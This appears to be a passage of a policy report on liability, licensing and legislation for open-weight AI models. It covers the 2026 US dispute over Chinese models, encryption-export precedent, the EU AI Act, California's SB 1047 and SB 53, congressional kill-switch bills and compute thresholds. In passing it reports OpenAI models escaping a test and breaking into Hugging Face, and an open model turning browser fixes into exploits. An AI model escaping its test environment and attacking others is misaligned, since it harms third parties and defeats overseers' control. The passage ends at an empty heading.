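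Companies that run models for customers can see more, but they have thin margins. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Suppose a host earns $5 million a year from serving a Chinese model. If it were strictly liable and faced a 3% yearly chance of a $200 million judgment, its expected loss would be $6 million a year, so it would drop the model. If it were liable only for ignoring a credible warning, and this cut the chance to 0.1%, its expected loss would be $200,000 a year.

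Deployers are best placed to prevent accidents, but they cannot see how a foreign developer trained a model. If they had to vouch for the training, they would in practice have to use a different model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would have a similar effect on government suppliers. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover the Defense Department and extend to "derivative models", including those that other developers built by fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). An American vendor may not know whether its base model is one of these derivatives.

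Importers are the least useful group to regulate. EU product law holds importers of machinery responsible for the goods they bring in, but anyone can import model weights by downloading them. If the law counted every downloader as an importer, a hospital would become responsible for a model it downloaded for its own use. A sensible definition would cover only the first company to offer a foreign model commercially in the country, and that company is usually already a host or deployer.

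None of these duties stops D from renting computers abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warned that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy concedes that offshore companies are hard to reach, but he compares the rules to gun bans, which he says improve safety even though some criminals still get guns. His argument is stronger for the largest models than for those that fit on a laptop.

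### The dispute of July 2026

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, a trade blacklist that would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies considered an official warning about Chinese models, and the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all three plans.

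In mid-July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the plans revived. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

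The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and Mozilla. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft. Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amazon also signed. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not one of them.

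The letter's signatories make an economic case for open weights and also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", but ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not address who should pay when a released model causes harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are seldom legitimate American businesses. Instead he wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and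 closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

Each side had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Decoder, again drawing on the New York Times, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature and Amodei's denial, though the companies may have wanted restrictions short of a ban.

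The government's first decisions favored the letter's supporters. The White House left open models out of its voluntary review, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states that it places no restrictions on them after release. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

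### The case that liability amounts to a ban

Suppose each of Qwen's 113,000 derivatives had a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a $200 million loss. A developer liable for all of them would expect to pay $22.6 million a year on average, and it could not reduce that amount by supervising people it has never met. It could avoid new liability only by publishing nothing more. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the law should not make developers "indefinitely liable" for what unknown third parties build.

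Such a rule would favour closed companies, which can monitor their customers and charge them for the risk. Compulsory testing might also favour large companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a company with plenty of capital. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

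The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that Chinese weights would remain available whatever the United States did to its own developers. It adds that someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as text. Masnick expects that, under restrictions, the wider open ecosystem would be built on foreign tools. Restrictions would also hurt small American firms. The head of the Little Tech Association, quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), called a ban "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies that use open models.

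Like the economic reply to Choi, this is a good case against strict liability but a much weaker one against negligence. A developer that takes reasonable care does not become negligent because 113,000 people download its model instead of ten, although the number of likely users affects how much care is reasonable. Chinese developers took the lead in open weights while no American statute made developers liable for derivatives of their models, so liability cannot explain that lead, though it could widen it.

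### The case that an exemption makes strangers pay

The hospitals in the invented case gained nothing from A's decision to publish. A may have gained customers and a reputation, and thousands of firms gained a cheap model. If the law exempts A, the hospitals and their patients bear some of the losses from a release that benefited others.

Open-weight models can harm people who never chose to use them, as an experiment summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before all users have received the update. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A closed model might do the same, but its operator could detect this use and block the account.

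Society often lets strangers bear small risks for a large common benefit, as it does with roads, and people who favour an exemption can point to this. Because drivers must still take care and usually carry insurance, the comparison supports a limit on damages or a shared compensation fund much better than it supports no duty at all.

### What openness has delivered

There is good evidence that open models are cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% as much. Mozilla signed the letter, but anyone can check its price comparison against list prices. If hosts or developers had to cover large legal claims, customers would lose some of that saving.

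Researchers also rely on open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Much of the work on removable safeguards also depends on published weights.

The evidence on defence is weaker. The Decoder reports that an alliance Nvidia launched for open security tools grew from a handful of members to more than 230. This growth shows that companies want such tools, but it doesn't show whether the tools stop more attacks than open weights enable.

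Many benefits of open models do not require a frontier model. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, made by a New Zealand broadcaster, and a program that runs on a farmer's phone without a signal and diagnoses cassava disease. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would not affect either.

### Has any law changed a release?

There is little evidence that a liability or disclosure law has stopped a developer from publishing weights. California's disclosure law had applied for eleven months when Amazon published Ergo. That is weak evidence that such laws don't deter open release, since California's requires little and Ergo may fall below the law's compute threshold.

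European regulation has changed the terms of a release. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of unpredictable regulation. The dispute was largely about using personal data for training. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied European companies the right to use the multimodal versions directly. Meta still released the files elsewhere, so the restriction mostly affected firms that comply with licences.

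A US chip rule has the clearest effect on release timing. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule as closing a gap in export controls. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

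These are forecasts, and the rule is not the only cause of the delay. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. Zhou reports, for example, that Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning text outsiders can extract by 90% to 99%. Chip controls also delay a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, and they give Z.ai no reason to test what it eventually publishes. The controls can give legislatures more time to write rules but cannot replace them.

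### Possible compromises

An exemption for small developers would protect university laboratories and start-ups from costs they cannot afford. But a small company can publish a very capable model, as the start-up Moonshot has, and the developer's size does not reduce the harm to victims. It would be better to exempt small developers from paperwork and help them pay for testing, while keeping the duty of care for anyone who publishes a model with dangerous abilities.

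A capability threshold fits the risk better. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, and the letter's signatories could accept this and still keep most of the benefits they describe. The threshold would have to depend on tests of an altered model, and someone would have to update it as models improve.

*Responsibility follows control* sets a much higher bar for blocking a release. The government would need clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause than it is with closed models and other tools people already have, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Ergo's release would easily be allowed, because a stronger Chinese model was already public. But if two developers were about to publish equally dangerous models, each could use the second condition to argue that blocking its own release would achieve nothing because the other would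 publish anyway. A government could answer this only by reviewing both releases together, which it cannot do if one developer is in Beijing and China does not cooperate.

The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including distillation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models in return, on a predictable schedule and once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable.

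The plan is attractive because it would put an evaluation before an irreversible step and give American firms an alternative to Qwen without banning anything. It also would not affect the hospitals' claim, since the protection covers antitrust liability, not tort liability.

The difficulty is setting the schedule. By Raschka's figures, an American laboratory would have to publish a model about three months old to match K3.1 Pro, which would mean giving away something it still sells. If it waited six months, it would offer roughly what Ergo already does. A fixed date would also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model, so the law should let a laboratory whose model fails evaluation miss the date without losing its protection.

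Political support for the protection also looks weak. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The administration dismissed a broader request, which would have let companies coordinate a slowdown, as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A laboratory that cannot get the protection has no reason to accept the schedule.

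## How have legislatures handled fast-moving technical questions?

Legislatures have usually taken years to write binding rules for a fast-moving technology, and the technology has kept changing while they worked. They sometimes act faster. California enacted a frontier AI law a year to the day after its governor vetoed a stricter one, and the EU took only about eight months to postpone parts of its AI Act. Congress spent much of 2026 drafting bills almost as quickly as new incidents occurred, but by early December it had passed no general law for frontier developers. Lawmakers often understood enough of the technology to act sooner, but disputes about who should regulate and how strictly caused most of the delay.

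### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The closest precedent for restricting published weights is the American government's attempt to restrict published encryption code, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials treated posting code on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it.

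In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, though a conviction would not have recalled the copies, and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, with its source code and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The next year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton had meanwhile moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so in 1997 the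 judge struck down that department's rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her, two to one.

The technology moved faster than either the court or the regulators. In the early 1990s the government let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. An attacker may have to try about 1.1 trillion keys to break 40-bit encryption. Each extra bit doubles that number, so 56-bit encryption has 65,536 times as many possible keys. In January 1997 another Berkeley student used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That month the government began letting companies export 56-bit software if they promised to give investigators a way to recover the keys. Eighteen months later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit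 key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Congress had expert advice on export controls for encryption. It had commissioned a study from the National Research Council, which in 1996 recommended loosening the controls step by step. In 1997 five House committees approved conflicting versions of a bill. Some would have freed exports, while others would have tightened control because the FBI and the intelligence agencies feared losing access to criminals' messages. The bill never reached the House floor.

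The Commerce Department ended the dispute over encryption exports without a new statute. Rules that took effect in January 2000 let people publish encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or a link. By then, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the old controls were costing American companies sales while doing little to keep encryption from foreigners.

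Critics of restrictions on open weights make the same argument about Chinese models, and the encryption case supports them on that point. The comparison is weaker on harm. Encryption mostly protects its users, and the government complained that it could no longer read some messages, whereas D's attack hurt strangers.

### Does the speech argument carry over to weights?

*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for treating code as speech, though people often cite it as having settled the question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's ruling in September 1999 so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government had already announced looser rules, the rehearing never happened, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether code is speech. A different appeals court did hold, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code.

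Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether the same was true of machine code. This argument is even harder to make for weights, because nobody learns a method by reading billions of numbers. A developer could reply that researchers do study weights, and that laboratories share their results by publishing them. That reply is somewhat persuasive for a university, but less so for a company that publishes a model to attract customers.

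The most useful precedent for a government is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, from 2001. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech, even in a form only machines can read, but upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under that approach, a rule about weights would survive if it served a substantial public interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

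Liability after the harm is the easiest kind of rule to defend on free-speech grounds, because nobody has to ask permission to publish. A licence is harder to defend. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision, and that they could not challenge a refusal in court. The MONITOR Act's drafters could meet all three objections by adding a standard for decisions, a deadline and a right of appeal to the courts. The speech argument therefore limits how Congress can design a licence for releasing weights, but it probably does not rule one out.

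### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people use them for. *AI Act*, a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, describes the proposal as distinguishing unacceptable, high and limited risks. Sorting by use works well for a program that screens job applicants, but badly for a model that can also write poetry and look for software flaws, because such a model has no particular use until somebody gives it one.

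The European Commission could have known about general-purpose models when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available to selected customers for ten months. But few products depended on GPT-3, and the language models that people could download were far weaker. National governments began adding language on general-purpose AI to the draft in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They published their agreed position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, and left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament added fuller duties for developers of these models to its own version in June 2023.

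By then the politics of open weights had changed too. Mistral, a French company, was founded in April 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal, and published its first weights that September. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, to avoid burdening European companies that had only just begun to compete. The deal negotiators reached in December, after three days of talks, kept the binding duties and the partial exemption for open-source models. The Act appeared in the official journal in July 2024.

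The chapter legislators added to the Act last was the first to place major burdens on developers. Its duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to start in August 2026. But the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament adopted it in June 2026, and it became law in July.

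Mills (2026) gives the final dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates has until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. If there are no further delays, the main rules of the original proposal will begin to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission published it.

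Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the EU has only given itself more time. That fairly describes the delay, which gives the standards bodies longer to finish but leaves most of the high-risk duties unchanged.

The delay makes little difference to A, whose duties as a developer come from the general-purpose chapter, but it helps a deployer that builds a hiring tool on A's weights. It is too early to judge how well the general-purpose rules work, because the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months. Adding them late was still better than leaving them out, because without them almost nothing in the Act would have applied to the developer of an open-weight model.

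### California's veto and second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not. Before training a model, a developer would also have had to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", according to the official summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database.

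Critics said the bill would end open release of the models it covered, because a developer cannot shut down copies of its weights on other people's computers. In response, legislators changed the final version to require a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled.

They also changed the rules on derivatives. Someone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model could become the developer of the result, and the original developer would no longer be responsible for it. The original developer remained responsible for modifications that cost less. B would have spent far less than $10 million removing the safeguards, so A would have had to take reasonable care before release to guard against that kind of change. But the hospitals would not have gained a new right to sue.

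These amendments show that a legislature can understand open weights well enough to fix a bad clause within months, but they did not win over the bill's opponents. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued publicly that the bill would harm open-source development, and Meta and OpenAI also opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, the news organisation CalMatters reported. His veto message also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The objection about size was a good one, but the one about settings was weaker because the EU had started from that approach and found that it did not work for general-purpose models.

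Newsom appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on what should replace the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued a final version in June (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on AI research, historical cases and simulations. According to CalMatters, the draft proposed encouraging companies to disclose a model's risks and vulnerabilities to developers who make their own versions of it. This would have suited open weights well, because a firm that fine-tunes A's model for a hospital could then learn about a weakness before passing it on to patients.

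Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September. The bill at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the rules on safety frameworks and transparency in July, after the experts had finished, so those rules went from draft to law in less than three months.

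SB 53 passed quickly, but without the general duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement, the parts of SB 1047 that developers most disliked. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the lighter approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, and presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. This only partly solves the problem for open weights, because evidence that arrives after a release can improve the next law but not the decision to publish that model.

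In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. By August the company was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluators and AI auditors. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft more safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

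The resulting recommendations came out exactly two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment;
- companies would report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting their models down;
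- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsom leaves office in January, so the next step is up to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). One auditing organisation wanted faster action and urged Newsom to call a special session.

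If the shutdown power becomes law in 2027, California will have taken about three years to enact an idea its legislature passed in 2024. A shutdown order would still do little about open weights, because it could not reach copies people have saved. Independent testing before deployment would matter far more for A's model if the new law, like SB 53, counts publishing the weights as deployment.

### Congress in 2026

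Members of Congress had studied open models well before 2026. In December 2024, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu found little evidence at the time for restricting them. DeepSeek published R1 the following month. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which showed how unpopular it was to preempt state laws without replacing them.

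The White House offered Congress a blueprint for a federal law in March 2026. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that it covered audits of frontier developers, whistleblowers, AI-assisted financial crime and job losses. The draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on using them.

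The main dispute was whether Congress or the states should have final authority, and hardly any of the objections were about how AI works. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The technology trade group NetChoice supported the general effort but worried that the audits would expose trade secrets.

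Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

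The bill came quickly, but it may not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could fix this with a short amendment, as California's legislators fixed the shutdown clause in SB 1047.

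The bill fits open weights even less well, because it would not cover most open-weight releases, and a developer it did cover could not comply after a release. It covers a system only if an operator earned at least $500 million from offering it in the previous year, and a model just released as a free download has earned nothing. A developer might break the law, however, by releasing the weights of a closed model that had earned that much.

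*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Most were probably narrow, since *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (The Sentinel, 2026) had reported in August that no general framework had got out of committee. The House did pass a bill on what data centres pay for electricity in the week of 17 September. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described an electricity measure of this kind as "relatively toothless", but also as the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections.

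In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy prepared an AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Later in September, supporters of two safety bills tried to fast-track them, but Republican senators blocked both attempts (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September the heads of six leading technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits.

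Drafting sped up again after the elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline. The SAFE draft text followed on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Beyer, a SAFE sponsor, said in the statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

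The bills changed a great deal between June and December. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development, while all three main bills in December would keep stronger state laws. The later bills are mostly better for open weights because they rely more on checking a model before release. If Congress had passed the June draft right away, it would have displaced much of California's law just as California was preparing to strengthen it. Delay can therefore improve a law, although nobody yet knows whether Congress will pass one.

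Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before the session ends. Very little time remains, because any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must start again. Lieu will then be better placed to help, since House Democrats, who will control the House's agenda, elected him chairman of their caucus in November. He is also drafting his own testing and disclosure bill. He accepts that federal rules can displace some state rules, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. That brings him close to Trahan's revised position and removes one of the main disagreements among the Democrats who will decide what reaches the floor.

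### How quickly can a legislature act?

Congress can pass a law about AI when it agrees on who should bear the duty. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024 and reintroduced it after it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

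That law also shows which questions are easier for Congress to settle. It regulates the person who publishes an image and the platform that displays it, both of whom still have some control over the image. It places no duty on the developers of open-weight image models, although people use altered versions of those models to make many of these pictures. Congress has found it much harder to decide what a developer owes for a model it no longer controls.

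State legislatures are faster still. They considered about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 145. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI and found about 210, of which about 20 passed. In December 2025 Trump warned the states not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so. Lau and colleagues recount that Newsom signed thirteen bills on children's safety online in one batch in September 2026, and another thirteen AI bills on the last day of the month.

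Most state AI laws deal with a particular use, such as deepfakes, companion chatbots or decisions to fire workers. Legislators can write these laws without deciding who is liable for a model's weights. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed general safety laws for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois could copy much of California's.

| Measure | Started | Outcome | Time taken |
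|---|---|---|---|
| Looser encryption export rules | Bernstein's request, 1992 | Commerce Department rule, January 2000 | Over 7 years |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Published, July 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Delay to the EU AI Act | November 2025 | Law, July 2026 | About 8 months |
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Under 8 months |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | Law, September 2025 | Under 9 months |
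| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | Law, May 2025 | 11 months |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, as part of a larger draft | Not passed by early December | 6 months so far |

SB 53 took nine months, which is quick for legislation but slow next to the average gap of four months that Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models. If a closed model showed a dangerous new ability on 1 January and a legislature started work the next day at California's pace, an open-weight model with the same ability would probably appear around the beginning of May. The governor would sign the law in late September, and it would take effect the following January.

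## Why do statutes fit the technology poorly?

Even a law that passes in time can cover the wrong models or require something that nobody can do. Legislators must write fixed definitions and thresholds for a changing technology, and those they have chosen mostly fit closed models from the largest companies. Many capable open-weight models fall below the size thresholds, and some laws require developers to keep controlling copies they have given away. Better technical advice would have prevented some of these problems, but others come from political bargains that lawmakers made knowingly.

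### Estimating training computation

Most laws on frontier AI apply only above a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a language model's training computation with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

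Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's.

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model with 671 billion parameters, of which only about 37 billion are active for any one token. The formula for training compute counts only the active parameters, so with 14.8 trillion training tokens the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later training that produced R1 added comparatively little. An official who used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

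| Law | Threshold | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Below | Below |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Below | Below |

The cost test in SB 1047 would have become outdated especially quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that only months after the bill passed, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model. A fixed sum also buys more computation each year as chips improve, so a dollar threshold exempts increasingly powerful models.

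Revenue tests measure the company instead of the model. The June draft of the Great American AI Act put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act set its comparable threshold at $50 million over three years, plus $1 billion of spending on AI. The tenfold difference between the revenue figures did not reflect a similar change in the danger of AI models.

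### How capable models stay below the line

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when a law passes takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, and falls below even the EU's threshold within three years.

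Distillation is another way to stay below the computation threshold. Along with R1, DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. SB 53 counts the computation used for a model's original training run and any later training by the developer, but it does not clearly count the computation used to train the larger model.

A model can also become more capable by using more computation at run time, either to reason for longer or to try a task repeatedly. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who pays for five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and the run-time computation doesn't count toward the training total. A company hosting the model could limit such use, but with open weights the user decides how much computation to use. Leicht argues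 in *A Moving Target* that the shift to run-time computation made the AI Act's threshold "onerous and confusing", and that it would have been hard to classify the leading models of 2025 under SB 1047's threshold.

These problems affect open-weight models more than closed ones. Open-weight developers usually reach a given ability some months after the leading closed developers, when reaching it takes less computation. A computation threshold set to cover today's leading models will therefore tend to miss the open-weight models that match them next year.

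Thresholds are still useful as a cheap first filter. A developer can calculate its training computation before it has a model to test, and a regulator can check the figure against the chips and electricity the developer used. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be much more expensive, and nearly all of them would be harmless. However, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), compute and monetary thresholds are "less sensitive to the risk profile" of a model than a trigger based on what AI can do, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

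The EU uses its threshold as an initial filter. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 has no comparable procedure for individual models, so R1 would remain outside the law however dangerous it proved to be.

A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would attach duties to companies that spend heavily on AI instead of to particular models. This would avoid arguments about which computation counts and cover everything a large company does, including work on models it never releases. But spending is another measure of size, so a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply would still escape the duties.

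### When does a modifier become a developer?

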